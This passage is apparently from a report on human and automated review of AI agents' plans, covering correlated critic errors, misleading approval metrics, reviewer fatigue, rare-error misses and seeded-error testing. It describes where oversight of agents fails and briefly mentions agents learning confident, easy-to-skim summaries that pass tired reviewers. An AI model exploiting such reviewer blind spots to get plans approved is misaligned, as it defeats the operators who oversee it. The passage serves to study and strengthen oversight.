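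Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. This is sensible when a bad explanation is a sign of a bad plan, but it also means that the design still selects plans partly for how well their explanations read. The critics therefore have to look at something other than the explanation.

### Critics that make different mistakes

An open agency protects the operator only to the extent that its critics' errors are independent of each other and of the proposer's. Suppose three critics replace the operator in the earlier example. Each misses 20 per cent of faulty plans, and a plan goes ahead only if all three pass it. If their errors are independent, all three miss a faulty plan 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20 per cent. In an intermediate case, the critics might share a blind spot, say one fault in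 ten that none of them can detect, and make independent errors on the rest. The table assumes, as before, that faulty plans are cheaper and that critics never reject a sound plan.

| Who reviews | Faults missed | Chance that the cheapest of 100 passing plans is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 89% |
| Three critics with the same errors | 20% | 89% |
| Three critics with a shared blind spot | 10% | 67% |
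| Three critics with independent errors | 0.8% | 8.5% |

Adding critics barely helps when most of the faults they miss are ones they all miss. If they share a blind spot covering 10 per cent of faults, even a hundred critics would miss those faults, and a wide search for low-cost plans would still find plans that contain them. Adding critics also causes more false alarms. If three independent critics each wrongly rejected 10 per cent of sound plans, together they would reject 27 per cent.

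Giving the roles to separate programs does not make their errors independent. Drexler stresses that his model describes roles, and that large models of any ability could fill any or all of them. If a language model proposes a plan and a copy of the same model criticises it, the copy is likely to have the same gaps.

Different models can also prefer the same plans. In the maths half of the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six reward models chose the same plan as GPT-4o in 66 to 72 per cent of pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about half, given how often each model picked the more helpful plan. Some of the extra agreement may come from correct judgements that the noisy labels counted as errors. The extra agreement was much smaller on trivia, where the reward models matched GPT-4o in 52 to 59 per cent of pairs. But GPT-4o also agreed with the human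 participants on more than two-thirds of pairs in both subjects, so an automatic critic will often favour the same plan as the operator, for the same reasons.

One way to make errors more independent is to give the critic different information, as Anthropic did when it withheld its coding agent's explanations from the automatic reviewer. Another is to have the critic try the plan out, because a system that runs a plan makes different mistakes from one that reads it. The AI agent that followed the maths and trivia plans best predicted which trivia plans helped people, and the reward models agreed with its results in only 35 to 43 per cent of pairs, which is less than chance.

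A critic could check the database move by running the whole plan on a test copy and counting the rows. It could test a schedule for landing aircraft only in simulation, and if the simulator uses the same model of the world as the planner, the simulation won't reveal errors in that model.

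## How to tell whether review catches errors

A company that has people review plans usually knows how many plans they approved and how long the reviews took, and it may also ask how confident the reviewers felt. It can't tell from this information whether the plans they rejected were the bad ones.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

In this hypothetical example, two reviewers each read the same 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are bad. Each rejects 30, but reviewer A catches nine of the bad ones and reviewer B catches only one. The last column shows a third reviewer who approves everything.

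| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Bad proposals stopped | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 21 of 990 | 29 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Correct decisions | 97.8% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Reviewer A catches 90 per cent of bad proposals and reviewer B catches 10 per cent, yet both have the same approval rate. A person who rejected 30 proposals at random would stop 0.3 bad ones on average, so reviewer B is only slightly better than chance. The share of correct decisions is also a poor measure, because when errors are this rare, someone who approves everything would score higher than either reviewer.

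Reviewer B may also have taken longer, perhaps by reading every line without comparing any with the original request. Reviewers can also become more confident while their accuracy stays about the same, as happened when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the display of an agent's work.

To distinguish the two reviewers, the company has to know which proposals were bad. It could audit a sample of approved proposals, but few of them are bad. Even if it checked 100 of reviewer B's 970 approvals without making a mistake, it would find no bad proposals about 37 per cent of the time.

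### Code that looked fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared what people thought of their own reviewing with what they did and which errors they caught. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had stopped. One began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

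The main experiment had 36 participants who knew basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three, and had to run automatic checks on the code before handing it over. In each round, one output was correct, one had a silent defect that the checks missed, and one had a visible failure that the checks caught and a comment pointed out. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

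In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers recorded prompts, code changes, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch measured heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated their workload, their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it. The researchers used these data to distinguish three kinds of oversight.

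| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How well people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Code inspection, test runs, questions to the agent |
| Effective | Whether people found and fixed the defect | The final code |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

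Their behaviour would also have looked reassuring in a log, because they went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But they tested a risk that came from the task's requirements in only 40, and produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more without a targeted test. An operator who can reject a plan doesn't have to repair it, so the closest equivalent to a catch rate here includes the 30 cases where they recognised the defect and the two they fixed without a targeted test, which makes 32 of 71, or 45 per cent.

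Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it, though the longer time is partly a result of finding the defect, because it includes fixing the code. Time was a poor guide when comparing tasks. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a function that merged class times, and one of 12 fixed its defect. They averaged 6.1 minutes on the billing function, and nine of 12 fixed that one. A rule that operators must spend at least eight minutes on each plan would not guarantee that they looked at the right thing.

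Gaze and heart activity did not reliably distinguish good review from bad. Self-ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing reviews by the same person. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

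The 39 per cent also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. They don't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code (the false-alarm rate).

### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

Operators may also get worse at review over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the current design of AI agents wears down the attention and skill that approval requires.

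One argument starts from the user's two jobs, doing their own work and supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, reasons and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and its constant requests lead to approval fatigue. It also takes over the work that kept the user's skills fresh, so after months the user is less able to recognise a bad step. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as it takes over more of the work.

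Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could compound. If developers train agents on tired users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a common problem with training on approval, and it gets worse as reviewers become less careful.

Some of these claims rest on evidence from agents, while others are inferences from older automation or other AI tools.

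| Claim | Earlier evidence the paper draws on | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated approvals reduce attention | Boredom among people supervising uncrewed vehicles, fatigue from medical alerts | Users' own accounts, and a lower catch rate after many prompts in Anthropic's test |
| Supervising makes people lose track of the work | Experiments on automation from the 1990s | Developers who felt distant from the code they had to review |
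| Skills fade | A study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies | No study that follows agent users over time |
| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to review | Research on AI models that flatter users | No test of the full loop |

The evidence about developers comes from an exploratory study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits could let errors through, but they aren't evidence that the developers used to review better.

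In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. This supports one part of the argument, that losing programming skill would probably make review worse. But people with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse. If using agents weakens people's reviewing over time, the more experienced users should have done worse. The experiment had only 36 participants, though, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

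Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies of six kinds:

- Slow people down at important points, for example by asking for their own decision before they see the agent's.
- Save approval for decisions that need human judgement, and group related steps for review.
- Monitor how people review, including with planted errors, which the paper calls canaries.
- Have people regularly do the work without AI, and train them to evaluate its output.
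- Schedule breaks, and rotate people between tasks.
- Choose reviewers who know the work and don't gain from approving it, and reward careful review over volume.

This position paper does not test these remedies on agents. It warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards whatever the company measures.

One objection is that review was poor to begin with. Anthropic's testers, for example, did badly even early in a session. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing one set of results. If people miss errors because they lack evidence or a reason to look for it, better tests and feedback would help more than breaks and rotation.

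Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say that no interface can fully make up for fatigue or a user's lack of expertise. They are right that a beginner can't always judge an expert's plan. It is not yet known whether using agents makes experts worse at catching errors. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people with planted errors over many months and compare them with a similar group that worked without agents.

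### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also miss more errors simply because errors become less common. If so, improving a planner could lower its operator's catch rate.

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much like a baggage screener looking at an X-ray. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In a second experiment, some kinds of target appeared more often than others, and people missed 11 per cent of the common ones, 25 per cent of the rarer ones and 52 per cent of the very rare ones. This suggests that frequent errors of one kind don't keep reviewers alert to rare errors of another.

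Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. They raised false alarms on 27 per cent of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20 per cent in normal work, although that difference could be due to chance. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since everyone in the laboratory knew they were in a study.

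Part of the effect in simple searches comes from answering too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants correct their previous answer. When 2 per cent of the displays contained targets, participants who could correct themselves missed 10 per cent of the targets, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. In later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect.

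In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people searching for targets whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets.

Permission prompts resemble these experiments fairly closely, because the user spends a few seconds on each one and the answer is nearly always yes. Reading a plan is different, because the operator has to reason about its steps and can reconsider before approving it. The operator may also not know what an error would look like, whereas the people in the experiments knew they were looking for a tool. So the figure of 30 per cent doesn't apply to plans, but operators probably still miss more errors when errors are rare, since radiologists also take their time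 and still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

Catch rates from experiments with agents call for caution because errors are usually common in those experiments. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and a third of the functions in *Looks Fine to Me* had a silent defect. People may catch a smaller share of errors when only 1 per cent of the plans they review are bad.

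A single correct output may make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result may not hold in a larger study.

### Testing review with seeded errors

Adding known errors to the operator's normal work solves the main problem with audits, because the company knows which plans are bad. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, already used in airports, that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard receive more training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same approach for people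 who approve the work of AI agents.

The test should include several kinds of error, with a separate catch rate for each. For the overnight database move, they might include these:

| Kind of error | Seeded example | How the operator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | The plan uses the server address from last month | Compare the address with the request |
| Missing step | Nobody compares the row counts | Look for each requirement in the plan |
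| Wrong order | The plan deletes the old database before the comparison | Read the steps together |
| Hidden effect | The account for the copy can also change the original | Look up the account's permissions |
| Bad combination | One step copies customer records to a test server, and another opens that server to contractors | Follow the data from step to step |

The test also needs sound plans that look unusual, to measure false alarms. Each operator should receive several plans with seeded errors, at random points early and late in a session, so that the company can tell whether an operator's catch rate falls as the session goes on. The company should repeat the test with short and long queues and ask operators to rate their workload in each. To separate the effect of a heavy workload from that of a hard problem, it can give some of the same plans to people with plenty of time.

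A catch rate from a small test is a very rough estimate. If operators catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60 to 78 per cent.

The company should then compare the arrangement against both no review and an automated reviewer. Suppose that reading each of the 1,000 proposals takes 2 minutes, wrongly rejecting a sound one wastes 30 minutes, and letting a bad one run wastes 1,000 minutes. The automated reviewer stops eight bad proposals, wrongly rejects 40 sound ones and takes no reading time.

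| Arrangement | Reading | False alarms | Missed errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer A | 2,000 | 630 | 1,000 | 3,630 |
| Reviewer B | 2,000 | 870 | 9,000 | 11,870 |
| Automated reviewer | 0 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

Reviewer B is worse than no review, despite having the same approval rate as reviewer A. Adding reviewer A after the automated reviewer would also take more time than it saved. Two bad proposals remain at that point, so reviewer A could save at most 2,000 minutes, while reading the other 952 proposals would take 1,904 minutes and false alarms would add about 600. Reviewer A's time would be better used on the few proposals where a mistake would waste far more than 1,000 minutes.

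The company may also need to test different amounts of review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. How much review an agent needs is hard to guess from how well it does alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

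### What seeded errors can miss

Reviewers who catch most seeded errors may still miss many real ones. People can seed only the kinds of errors they have thought of, and the planner's worst mistakes may be ones nobody expected.

Repeated tests can also teach operators to find the kinds of errors used in the tests. When Becker and colleagues added test targets with feedback to a search for rare letters, people found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. But people improved mainly at finding targets that matched the ones in the tests. If a company's tests always use wrong server addresses, its catch rate may rise while its operators remain just as likely to miss a deleted backup.

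Operators who expect tests may also look harder. Adding 20 seeded errors to the 1,000 proposals would raise the share of bad ones from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent, which could improve the catch rate too. The test would then measure how well operators review while being tested, and they might catch fewer errors if the company stopped testing them. Seeding errors less often would change the work less, but the test would take much longer. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to add 100 cases without noticeably raising the share with cancer.

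If the tests are permanent, the extra care is a benefit, though probably not a dependable one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked, adding short periods of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

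An operator who misses a seeded error will approve a bad plan, so the company needs a way to stop that plan before it runs. This is easy when the planner waits for approval of the whole plan, because a program can cancel the seeded plan after the operator approves it. It is harder when an agent asks for approval during a run, because the agent's next steps depend on the result of the approved step. The company could run the seeded task on a separate copy of the system, but the operator must not be able to tell the copy from the real system.

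Real errors discovered later can show which kinds are missing from the test. If a plan damages a database because it relied on an expired backup, the company can add expired backups to its seeded errors and find out whether other operators would have noticed.
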